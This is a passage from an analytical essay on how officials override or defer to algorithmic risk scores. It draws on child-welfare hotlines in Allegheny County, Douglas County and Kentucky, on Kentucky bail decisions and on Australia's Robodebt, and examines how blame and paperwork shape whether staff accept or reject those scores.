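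A second estimate is relevant to Haim and Vaithianathan's proposal for a stronger presumption that high scores lead to investigations. When teams had no score, the children with a risk score of 20 whose reports they closed went on to have far more worrying hospital visits than average. When teams could see the score, the equivalent children had close to the average number. Teams had already found most of the endangered children in this group, so a rule requiring them to investigate the rest would have added many investigations for little benefit.

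Vaithianathan and her colleagues, not Grimon or Mills, built the tool. The developers' research center supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group, and the trial was part of a research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. These ties are less of a concern than they would be in a before-and-after study by a tool's own developers, because the trial used outside hospital records, but a replication by an independent team would still be valuable.

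### Evidence of poor overrides

Green's doubts about human review come partly from experiments in which people were much worse at telling when a score was wrong. In 2019, he and Yiling Chen recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to make predictions about criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the participants' predictions were less accurate than the score's, and they could not judge how accurate their own predictions or the score's were. Their responses to the scores also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier than white ones.

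These participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect any defendant's freedom. But officials can also misuse a score, for example through selective adherence, which means following advice that fits what they already believe and rejecting advice that does not. An official who does this can override scores often and still be a poor safeguard, because the overrides reproduce the official's own prejudices.

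Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found a pattern consistent with this. As Cheng and Chouldechova describe it, the state's policy recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants at the same risk level, but racial disparities grew after its introduction. For moderate-risk defendants, the default was release without a payment, and judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Disparities also grew partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more readily than judges elsewhere.

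De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland, where people miscalculated some of the sentences recommended to judges. It found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offenses and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny County's screeners did the reverse, correcting scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. Officials in both places caught errors in one direction better than in the other, so catching some errors doesn't mean they catch the ones that matter most to the person affected.

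De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for signs of selective adherence by race and income in Allegheny County, using reports whose correct score called for an investigation. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated more of these reports for both Black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. Investigation rates did not vary with the poverty of the neighborhood. These are averages, so individual screeners could still have been prejudiced, but the results look nothing like the pattern in Kentucky.

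### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably what people know besides the score. Allegheny County's screeners hear the caller's story and can open the original records. The Colorado teams read the full allegation aloud before looking at the score. In both places, staff had information that the model lacked or had miscounted. Experience may explain some of the contrast with Green and Chen's participants, but junior and senior screeners had similar results, which suggests that years in the job matter less than access to the case.

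The kind of error matters too.

| Problem with the score | What an official needs to correct for it | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing history makes it too low | The original records | Allegheny County's staff often did |
| A fault makes it too high | Signs of safety, and the confidence to close the report | Allegheny County's staff did so less often |
| The model ignores the new allegation | The caller's account | Colorado's teams apparently did |
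| The software misinterprets a whole class of cases | The software's assumptions, or many similar cases to compare | None of the studies tested this |

Ruth's score belongs in the last row, and Imran could see neither the payroll records nor the vendor's assumption. The success of Allegheny County's screeners suggests what his agency should have given him, starting with the records behind the total, but it is not evidence that he could have caught the error.

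Showing officials every input might not be enough for them to tell when a score is wrong. Allegheny County's tool displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that screeners might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs. But screeners might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records, which would have made them more likely to miss a child in danger.

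The fault lasted for more than two years while screeners made up for it one family at a time. Each low score could look like an ordinary difference between a screener's judgment and the model's score. Finding the fault required comparing the program's inputs with the county's records across many families, which was not a screener's job. A manager could reasonably have questioned a screener who accepted a score of 6 for a family with several earlier removals in its file, but could not reasonably have blamed that screener for failing to discover that the software was broken.

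## Whether overriding costs an official more than following

Rejecting a score often takes an official more work than accepting it, and if somebody later comes to harm, the file will show that the official went against the system. An official might therefore accept a score they doubt. The same file can protect an official who followed the system, so a tool may lower the risk of blame for following a score and raise it for overriding one.

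### What officials have to do to override

Allegheny County's early rules made it harder to close a high-risk report than to investigate a low-risk one. The county's Department of Human Services wrote in 2019 that overrides of the high-risk default "are documented and reviewed".

Kentucky's child-abuse hotline also makes closing a report the harder choice. Its workers fill in an intake checklist from Structured Decision Making, the set of assessments also used in Los Angeles. A report qualifies for investigation if the worker ticks any listed type of maltreatment, and otherwise it does not. Before the worker's shift ends, a supervisor must approve every report that meets none of the criteria, even though the worker has followed the tool, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake*. A worker and supervisor can also agree to change how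 soon an investigator responds if the case has unusual features. The manual has replaced its old term for this, "discretionary override", with the less defiant-sounding "consultative decision".

A worker who answers the tool's questions can also get the outcome they want without recording an override, because ticking a box or leaving it blank changes the recommendation. The Los Angeles caseworkers who filled in their forms after deciding could do the same. Kentucky's supervisors are supposed to check that the answers are accurate.

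Kentucky's bail judges could override most easily. From 2011, state law recommended that they release most defendants without money bail, but a judge could override this by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court employee on the phone.

| Setting | To follow the tool | To depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, high-risk report | No explanation | A written reason, which the county reviews |
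| Allegheny County, low-risk report (2019 rule) | No explanation | No explicit approval from a supervisor |
| Kentucky hotline, report that fails the criteria | A supervisor's approval | An exception from a list, which a supervisor reviews |
| Kentucky bail, low or moderate risk | No explanation | A few spoken words |

Some researchers want overriding to take effort. When Haim and Vaithianathan proposed that teams give reasons for closing a high-risk report, they expected the rule to create "more friction in the process" and make staff rely on the score more. Having to give reasons would make some people think harder before rejecting an accurate score, but would also discourage them from rejecting an inaccurate one.

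### A worked example

An invented case shows how paperwork and blame combine. A screener thinks that a child has a 2 percent chance of serious harm if the hotline closes the report. An investigation takes the screener 0.5 units of effort, and an override takes 1. If the screener closes the report and the child comes to harm, the blame is as bad for the screener as 100 units of effort when there is no tool. It is equivalent to only 20 units if the screener followed a low-risk default, because the screener can point to the tool, and to 150 if the screener overrode a high-risk default, because the warning is on file.

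| Situation | Cost of investigating | Expected cost of closing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.5 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Investigate |
| Low-risk default | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | Close |
| High-risk default | 0.5 | 1 + 0.02 × 150 = 4 | Investigate |

The child is in the same danger in all three rows. A screener who considers only the consequences for themselves would investigate if there were no tool, but would close the report under a low-risk default. The default protects the screener and also spares the family an investigation.

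More generally, the screener closes the report when

pB + k₁ < c + k₂

where p is the chance of harm, B is the blame if harm follows, and c is the cost of an investigation. The cost of an override is k₁ if closing the report departs from the default and k₂ if investigating does. Whichever choice needs no override has a k of zero.

Without a tool, the screener closes a report only if the chance of harm is below 0.5 percent. Under the low-risk default, the cutoff rises to 7.5 percent, mostly because the blame is lower. If overriding added no cost, the screener would still close the report in the example, because closing would cost 0.4 and investigating 0.5. If overriding cost 1 but the blame stayed at 100, the screener would investigate, because closing would cost 2 and investigating 1.5.

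Under the high-risk default there is no cutoff. A screener who is certain that the child is safe would still investigate the family to avoid the paperwork of an override, because an override is weighted at 1 and an investigation at 0.5.

Allegheny County's supervisors clearly do not weigh these decisions exactly as the model does, because they overrode 39 percent of the high-risk defaults and the model predicts they would override none. They may care about the burden on the family or on the investigators, but a supervisor would close the report in the example only if the burden of an investigation exceeded 4 units, eight times the figure in the model. Or they may expect less blame than the model assumes.

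The county's list of frequently asked questions includes "Will caseworkers be afraid to 'defy the score?'" The county replied that supervisors have full discretion and often override the mandatory label. This suggests that not every supervisor was afraid, but some could still have investigated families they would otherwise have left alone. While version 1 was in use, staff investigated 61 percent of reports with the mandatory label and 47 percent of those in the next band down, which carried no default. Part of that gap must reflect the greater risk in the top band, and the rest could be the effect of the default.

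### Kentucky's bail judges

Better evidence comes from Kentucky's courts, where judges had the scores before they began receiving recommendations. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

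Throughout that period, a checklist scored each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again, up to 24 points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court employee described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes. From June 2011, the new law recommended release without a payment for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the points were calculated.

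The judges could already ask for the risk level, so a recommendation based on it gave them no new information about the defendant. If they cared only about information, the law should have had no effect on them. But if the recommendation reduced the consequences they faced for mistakes, they should have released more people in the two groups it covered.

Albright's explanation of the second possibility is similar to the worked example. A judge who releases someone without requiring a payment gets the blame if that person commits a crime. Keeping the person in jail is less risky for the judge, because nobody can find out whether the person would have committed one. A judge who releases someone can use the recommendation as an excuse, which shifts some of the blame to the legislature.

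Release without a payment rose by 50 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, measured against the trend for high-risk defendants. The recommendation accounted for only part of this increase, because the law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, and some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased release without a payment by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the high-risk cutoff.

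As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges did not need a checklist to see that these people were low-risk, but their rate of release without a payment rose by about 15 percentage points.

The study convincingly shows that the recommendation changed decisions, but the reason is less certain because the court records do not measure blame or fear of it. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect a recommendation from the legislature, or taken it as a sign of what the public wanted. Albright appropriately claims only that the results are "consistent with" lower liability, and supports this explanation with anecdotes. In New York City, for example, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

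Even with this protection, judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. Before the law, they had released about a third of all defendants without a payment, and a 50 percent increase would bring that rate to about half. Albright's earlier work found that judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black defendants, and in those cases they gave up the excuse of having followed it.

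Kentucky's law also covered only half of the worked example. It never recommended detention, so the study cannot show whether judges fear releasing a defendant against a tool's advice. The evidence for that fear is anecdotal. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after someone given a low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist worried about how it would look to receive a high-risk warning about someone and, in effect, "just let them go". These stories make the fear believable, but they don't show how often it changes a decision.

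Judges are also an imperfect guide to hotline screeners. Judges have more independence and a public role, and they may lose an election over a mistake. A screener is more likely to worry about a supervisor, an employer or, in a few cases, a prosecutor.

### The Gabriel Fernandez prosecution

Gabriel Fernandez was an eight-year-old boy from Palmdale, California, whose mother and her boyfriend tortured and killed him in May 2013. Los Angeles County's child-welfare department had provided services to the family and closed its case about six weeks before he died, according to the California Court of Appeal.

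In March 2016 prosecutors charged two of the department's social workers, Stefanie Rodriguez and Patricia Clement, and their supervisors, Kevin Bom and Gregory Merritt. Each faced one felony count of child abuse and one of falsifying public records. Prosecutors alleged that they had mishandled evidence of abuse and missed repeated warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charges dismissed against social workers linked to Gabriel Fernandez’s killing* (2020).

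The child-abuse law applied to anyone who "willfully causes or permits a child to suffer", according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Appeals Court Refuses to Reconsider Dismissed Charges Against Social Workers*. In January 2020 the appeal court ruled by two to one that the law did not cover the four social workers, because they had no duty to control the abusers and Gabriel was not in their care or custody. The court also held that they were not "officers" under the law on public records, according to ABC7's *Gabriel Fernandez case*.

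The court refused to reconsider, and District Attorney Jackie Lacey conceded that "state law is not on our side", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Charges Dismissed Against Social Workers in Torture and Death*. A judge formally dismissed the charges on July 16, 2020, more than four years after prosecutors filed them.

The case is poor evidence about overriding a risk tool. The court decided the appeal on the basis of the defendants' legal duties, and under its reasoning, following or rejecting a risk assessment would have made no difference. It held only that these two criminal laws did not apply to the defendants, and it did not endorse their work.

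The prosecution does show how much an official may have to fear when a child dies. The four spent years facing felony charges that a court eventually found had no legal basis. A social worker elsewhere who followed the news would have good reason to raise their estimate of the blame they could face. In the worked example, doubling the blame with no tool from 100 to 200 would halve the cutoff for closing a report, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. More families would face an investigation, and staff would find a low-risk default more attractive as protection.

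A supervisor's consent did not protect anyone in this case either, as prosecutors charged the supervisors along with the social workers. Requiring a second signature on an override may spread the blame, but it can also give a supervisor a reason to refuse.

### Kentucky's closed reports

If following a tool protects staff, then when they follow it and something goes wrong, criticism should fall on the tool or the agency. Kentucky is a recent case, though a very early one. The state closes about half of its reports of abuse and neglect without an investigation. *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026), a Kentucky Lantern investigation, found that dozens of children with previously closed reports die or nearly die every year.

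The hotline's checklist sets criteria for an investigation and does not predict risk from past records, but it does produce automated recommendations. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's October 2026 staff report, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, lists common criticisms of the process's design: the criteria are narrower than state law, the process does not link repeated reports about a child, and the neglect criteria fail to distinguish neglect from poverty.

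The first political response also went beyond individual screeners. Within days of the investigation, Governor Andy Beshear called for money to hire more social workers and for a review of the whole system, according to The Louisville Focal's *Beshear Calls Child Abuse Deaths a 'Tragedy'* (2026).

The screeners may have escaped blame because the investigation covered dozens of cases at once, and a pattern of that size suggests a problem with the system. That explanation is simpler than crediting the checklist, though the checklist may have helped too. Gabriel's death, by contrast, involved one boy and a few identifiable employees. Elish drew a similar contrast between sudden accidents and the slow discovery of the Therac-25 overdoses. If one of Kentucky's cases leads to a lawsuit, lawyers will probably ask which boxes the screener ticked, and the checklist will protect the screener only if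 the answers were right.

### Making the choices more equal

One remedy is to require officials to give a reason for either choice. An official who accepts a high-risk default would then have to explain why the family needs an investigation, just as an official who rejects it has to explain why it doesn't.

In the worked example, this would not change the screener's choice under either default. If a written reason adds a burden of 1 whether the screener follows or overrides the default, the screener under the low-risk default would still close the report, because closing carries a burden of 1.4 and investigating 1.5. But the cutoff for closing would fall from a 7.5 percent chance of harm to 2.5 percent, so a screener who saw a 5 percent chance would now investigate. Under the high-risk default, a screener who was almost certain that a child was safe would now be better off closing the report.

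Removing the extra blame for an override alone is not enough either. Suppose the agency treated a well-reasoned override as leniently as following a default, so that the blame for a harmful override fell from 150 to 20. The results for the high-risk report would be as follows.

| Change under the high-risk default | Cost of investigating | Expected cost of closing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 |
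| Reasons for both choices | 1.5 | 4 |
| Less blame for a well-reasoned override | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Both changes | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Closing the report becomes the better choice for the screener only when both changes are made together. Whether the screener should close a report with a 2 percent chance of serious harm also depends on the effects on the child and the family, which these numbers leave out. If an agency reduces blame for everyone, its staff could close dangerous reports too readily. The agency first has to decide how much risk justifies an investigation, and then check whether its rules lead staff to set the threshold higher or lower.

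Writing reasons also takes time. If each took five minutes, Allegheny County's roughly 15,000 screening decisions a year would require about 1,250 hours, more than half of one full-time job. A large hotline could probably manage that. For Imran, who has twelve minutes per file, five minutes of writing would leave less time to look for an error.

Staff may also write the same few words every time. Kentucky's judges could satisfy their rule with "flight risk", and a screener could satisfy this one with "score high, history of reports". A more practical rule would require reasons for only a random sample of accepted defaults and have someone review them as carefully as the overrides. An agency that reviews only overrides will collect many examples of staff wrongly rejecting the tool and very few of staff wrongly accepting it, so its records could make the tool look better than it is.

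An agency cannot control what newspapers or prosecutors do, but it can decide in advance what it will say about an official who followed its default. Allegheny County has said that its supervisors have full discretion, so if a supervisor accepts a low-risk default and the child is later hurt, the decision to close the report counts as the supervisor's own. The supervisor gets the protection described in the worked example only if the county's leaders are willing to say that the default was theirs.

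## What caseworkers say about working with risk scores

Allegheny County says its supervisors have full discretion to reject a score, but some of its staff say they have accepted scores they thought were wrong because they believed managers were watching how often they disagreed. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine of the county's screeners and four supervisors, and watched all but two of them at work. During about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews, screeners took 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors made 14 decisions.

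### Guessing how the score works

Most of the staff knew very little about the model, even after years of using it. They remembered learning how to run a score, but few recalled anyone telling them which records the model used or how much each one counted. One screener asked the interviewer about this. The county publishes detailed technical documents about the model online, but it told its staff little because it worried that they would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

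Staff worked out what they could about the scores for themselves. Screeners bet on a family's score before running it. Some staff ran a report with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered. Their guesses were often good. They correctly thought earlier reports raised a score. They also thought adding people raised it, but in the model, additional children lower it. One screener said the allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a report and saw the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing in the report seemed to have changed.

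These beliefs affected decisions. When separated parents kept reporting each other, staff often attributed the high score to the number of reports and gave it less weight. They also used information the model lacked. In one case, they thought the score was high mainly because it included the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. In another, they investigated a family with a low score because the caller had described a concerning relative who was visiting.

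This helps explain how the county's screeners made up for the software fault that gave some families the wrong score. They were checking the caller's story and the family's circumstances, which the fault did not affect. But a screener who wrongly believes that the score ignores the allegation could also reject a correct score for that reason.

### Pressure to agree

Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. They knew of no official limit on overrides, but some felt they had overridden the default too often in certain months. One supervisor described helping screeners with reports that had the high-risk label but no safety concerns, and said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgment.

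When supervisors gave in to this pressure, investigators complained to them about visiting families for no good reason. The supervisors could not easily explain the visits, because investigators never see the score.

The worked example of a screener's choice included only the effort involved and the blame if a child is hurt. It left out pressure over the number of overrides, which a supervisor can face even if every override was right.

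Supervisors can use the written explanation for an override to report a score that looks wrong. Staff found these explanations tedious to write and often heard nothing back. The replies they did get tended to defend the score. "We are told why we're wrong," one said. Some had stopped giving feedback, and staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before. If they are right, the override rate has probably fallen from the 39 percent of the tool's first two years.

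### What staff wanted instead

One screener hated the tool and thought it should have no role. All four supervisors and some screeners used it when they were unsure about a report. Another screener found it a helpful check on personal bias, for example when a report described a dirty house and the screener might be playing down a risk.

Many caseworkers wanted to know which facts had produced a score, and some wanted to remove a fact to see how the score changed. Some also wanted reasons they could give to the people affected. Scores in the middle of the range, such as 12, were especially frustrating because they did not help staff make a yes-or-no decision.

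Some staff would have been dissatisfied even with a better display. Staff saw their job as deciding whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicts whether the child will be removed within two years. One screener also pointed out that investigating a family makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child.

Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies work with their staff to develop measures of a good decision. In Allegheny County, that could mean reviewing whether overrides were sound as well as counting them.

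Staff who say in interviews that they ignore the score may be wrong about themselves, though the evidence here is a single case. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers later watched the same person plan to close a report, see a high score and recommend an investigation instead. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low to trigger the default.

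### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

With recordings, researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or admit. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, which covered 207 reports. The county filmed 11 more meetings but did not save those recordings properly. Teams with access to a score opened it only after they had discussed the report.

Staff welcomed a score that agreed with them. They said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision. Middling scores got little attention. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score were likely to be removed from home, but teams discussed only the score.

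When staff disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to a parent's drinking, or left out something they knew about the family. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the past concerns about the family. In a neglect case with the same score, a caseworker pointed out that the boy had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

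Some of these explanations were sound. The tool did not use the new allegation, so an injured child from a family with no history could get a very low score. Other explanations were mistaken. Staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, which did not cover the technical details, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

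A team that accepts every score that agrees with its own view and finds fault with the rest will learn little from the tool, and this looks like selective adherence. But these teams had already read the allegation and discussed the family, so they often had good reason to trust their own view. The transcripts do not show which decisions turned out to be right.

A high score changed the decision on two reports. The first was a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, and the team had planned to close it. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take their uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. The second was a report of sexual abuse, which the team was closing because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker was no longer comfortable with that, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and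 proposed a joint investigation. Only some of the 207 reports had a visible score, so the decision changed in a larger share of those reports than two in 207.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between the scores and the teams' decisions (logistic regression coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04), which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. But the estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, a child with a score ten points higher could have nearly twice the odds of an investigation. An association would not have proved influence either, since a long family history can independently worry a caseworker and raise a score.

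One team had decided to close a report but worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". Most teams kept to their decisions without mentioning any such fear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff feel powerless against a risk score.

The teams knew about the cameras. "This is why they're watching us," one caseworker remarked, and people who know they are being watched may take more care to show independent judgment. Eiermann and colleagues think staff censored themselves little, since they chatted freely about their personal lives and did not know what the researchers were looking for. But the transcripts would not show it if a caseworker saw a low score and silently dropped an objection. The meetings also took place early in the tool's use, before any pressure over overrides had much time to build.

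Another study suggests that supervisors and other staff may see the same tool differently. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) conducted 26 interviews and seven observations in two county agencies, then checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of information and accountability. Practitioners said they had trouble understanding it and that it did not fit well with the content of reports or the legal requirements for acting on them.

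### When staff can change only the answers

Caseworkers at a private agency in Wisconsin had less authority over one of their tools. Saxena and colleagues spent eight months there, observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. A later study, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), drew on two years of observation and 80 meetings. It repeats some of the earlier interview material, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

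The state required the agency to use a tool called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A caseworker rates a foster child on 104 items, mostly using what the foster parents say, and the tool recommends mental-health services, a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and a monthly payment to the foster parents. It does not predict abuse. The caseworker repeats the assessment every six months, and the payment goes down if good care has improved the child's behavior.

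Staff could not change the payment directly, so they changed the ratings. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees recognized that caseworkers did this. Many said the basic payment was too low and foster parents might give up a child if the payment fell. Experienced staff taught new staff how to raise a rating without attracting attention. Staff also adjusted ratings when the recommended type of home had no space, or when they expected a child to get worse. One child, for example, became severely depressed every holiday season, and the form had no place to record that in advance.

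Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", because staff are trying to make a badly designed system work for the family. But exaggerated ratings can also do harm by sending children to therapy they do not need. One case manager described a therapist asking a child, "why are you so sad?", and the child replying, "I'm not sad."

Entering a false rating also changes who deserves the blame. The caseworker gains more control over the result than the rules intended, but is then responsible for the false record. Staff could legitimately ask a supervisor to approve an exceptional payment instead, but they seldom had time. A proper CANS assessment could take hours, and caseworkers' annual performance reviews depended partly on submitting assessments promptly.

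Forms can also misrepresent a caseworker's view when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared caseworkers' notes with their own ratings on a risk form, using data from 2,000 cases in Washington State. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk 31.5 percent of the time. Part of the difference may come from when staff wrote the notes or from what each document was for. Still, investigators who read only the form could badly misjudge what the caseworker knew.

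Seventeen of the 20 Wisconsin staff did, however, like that another tool, 7ei, left room for open discussion. The agency had developed it to help teams discuss a child's trauma and relationships. A team scores seven areas together and plans what to do, but the tool does not recommend a decision. Eleven interviewees said it added to their workload. The agency's leaders had decided against combining the seven scores into one because they expected staff to manipulate a single number.

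Australia went further than Wisconsin by removing an override that staff had expected to have. Assessors collect information about older people who need help at home, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool assigns each person one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that official guidance in May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the result. They lost that power on November 1, 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The government says the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI.

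The minister responsible, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. The result does depend on the assessor's answers, but that also makes it easy to blame the assessor for a result they cannot correct. Monique Ryan, an independent member of Parliament, accused the department of doing this, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

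HelloCare (2026) reported that by June 2026 there had been 989 requests for review, and a senator had proposed a bill to restore the override. The department instead decided to let assessors reopen and amend their assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors who think a result is wrong may now be tempted to change the answers until they get the result they think is right, as Wisconsin's caseworkers did.

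Of these systems, Australia's comes closest to a moral crumple zone, because staff have no authority over the result and the department has reportedly blamed them for it. But the evidence comes from politicians and the trade press, and it does not show that any individual assessor faced a penalty.

### Benefits offices

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses automation to help with disability claims. Robert Orifici, a technology official there, told a congressional hearing that every claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation," FedScoop reported. The employees have quotas to meet, and Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that it was "really hard" to work both quickly and well.

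Their union, the American Federation of Government Employees, said that errors threw claims processors out of the department's system several times a day (AFGE 2026). The union argues that if an employee who normally completes eight claims loses an hour this way, the quota for that day should be seven. Managers are supposed to exclude the lost time, but the union said they did so inconsistently and that staff resented "being punished for technological failures beyond their control".

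This fits the definition of a moral crumple zone, although the system crashed rather than making a wrong recommendation. The union has an interest in presenting its members' case strongly, and its statement does not show how many people missed a quota because of crashes. It does describe a problem that sign-off rules overlook, which is that crashes leave employees less time to check the next claim.

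Staff may also want different help from what designers offer. Kawakami and colleagues cite workshops in which data scientists focused on predicting who would stay unemployed long-term, while job-placement caseworkers wanted fundamentally different support.

### How much power staff describe

The accounts differ most on whether staff can change a result.

| Condition | Where staff had it | Where staff lacked it |
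|---|---|---|
| Authority | Teams in Douglas County closed reports with scores of 19 | Australian assessors could not change a funding level |
| Understanding | Douglas County's staff knew that the score left out the new allegation | Allegheny County's staff had to guess what the score counted |
| Time | Douglas County's teams could spend up to 40 minutes on a difficult report | Wisconsin's caseworkers could not interview everyone a CANS assessment called for |
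| Freedom from blame | Most Douglas County teams kept their decisions without mentioning any fear | Some Allegheny County staff feared an accusation of not using the tool |

Screeners at child-abuse hotlines in both counties could reject a score and had information that helped them do it, so the claim that hotline staff are powerless is too strong. But staff in Allegheny County felt that disagreeing too often would count against them, and they knew too little about the model to argue with the people who defended it.

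Inexperienced staff may have less power than these accounts suggest. The Wisconsin researchers chose experienced people because most case managers leave within two years. Only two of their 20 interviewees were case managers. A program director there said new recruits were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day".

The child-welfare staff in these studies talked about the risk of disagreeing with a tool. None of the studies describes an agency punishing a worker for following a wrong score, which is what a moral crumple zone would involve. Such punishment may be rare, but researchers who visit an office interview people who still work there, so they would have missed anyone who had lost their job over a bad decision.

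## Who was held responsible when benefits systems failed

When a system fails on a large scale, inquiries and lawsuits usually leave a public record of who took the blame. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, automated benefits systems wrongly accused many thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. In all three places, the authorities first blamed the claimants, and the main official findings later went against agencies and senior officials. If sign-off worked as its critics fear, the blame would have fallen on caseworkers.

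### How Robodebt created false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's federal government used an automated process known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved compensation for its victims, describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not was given a debt, which the department could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

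Suppose a claimant, Tom, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. His tax record shows A$26,000, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. Tom truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the system calculates that he had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights, or A$13,000 altogether. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not.

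Averaging was also unlawful, because entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had raised this problem in late 2014. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued even after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

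### Officers who objected

Frontline officials were part of the process throughout. Compliance officers did the first reviews by hand in 2015, a year before the online system started. One of them, Colleen Taylor, noticed that the process did not collect all the information needed to calculate a debt. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and a staff help desk that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

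Taylor then took her concerns to more senior managers, and on January 25, 2017, she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. That day, Campbell sent staff an email assuring them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that this assurance was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired in mid-2017.

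Other staff described similar experiences. Taren Preston, a social worker at the department until 2019, told the inquiry that senior employees answered concerns with "so sad, too bad", according to The QLDR's *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*. Johnson's (2023) *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* describes anonymous submissions from staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. Anonymous submissions are hard to check, but Taylor's emails show that at least one officer recognized the problem early.

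Unlike Imran, Taylor had evidence that the result was wrong, but she had no authority to stop using averaging. An officer in her position who kept processing debts would have known about the harm without being able to prevent most of it. That officer might deserve some criticism for carrying on, but much less than the people who received the warnings and could have stopped the program.

In 2017, after public criticism, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the process, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and avoid scrutiny of its basic features. According to the Attorney-General's Department, between 52 and 66 percent of debts over the next three financial years still relied on averaging. An officer at the manual step might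 have caught a wrong figure in one person's file, but could not have made averaging lawful.

### From claimants to senior officials

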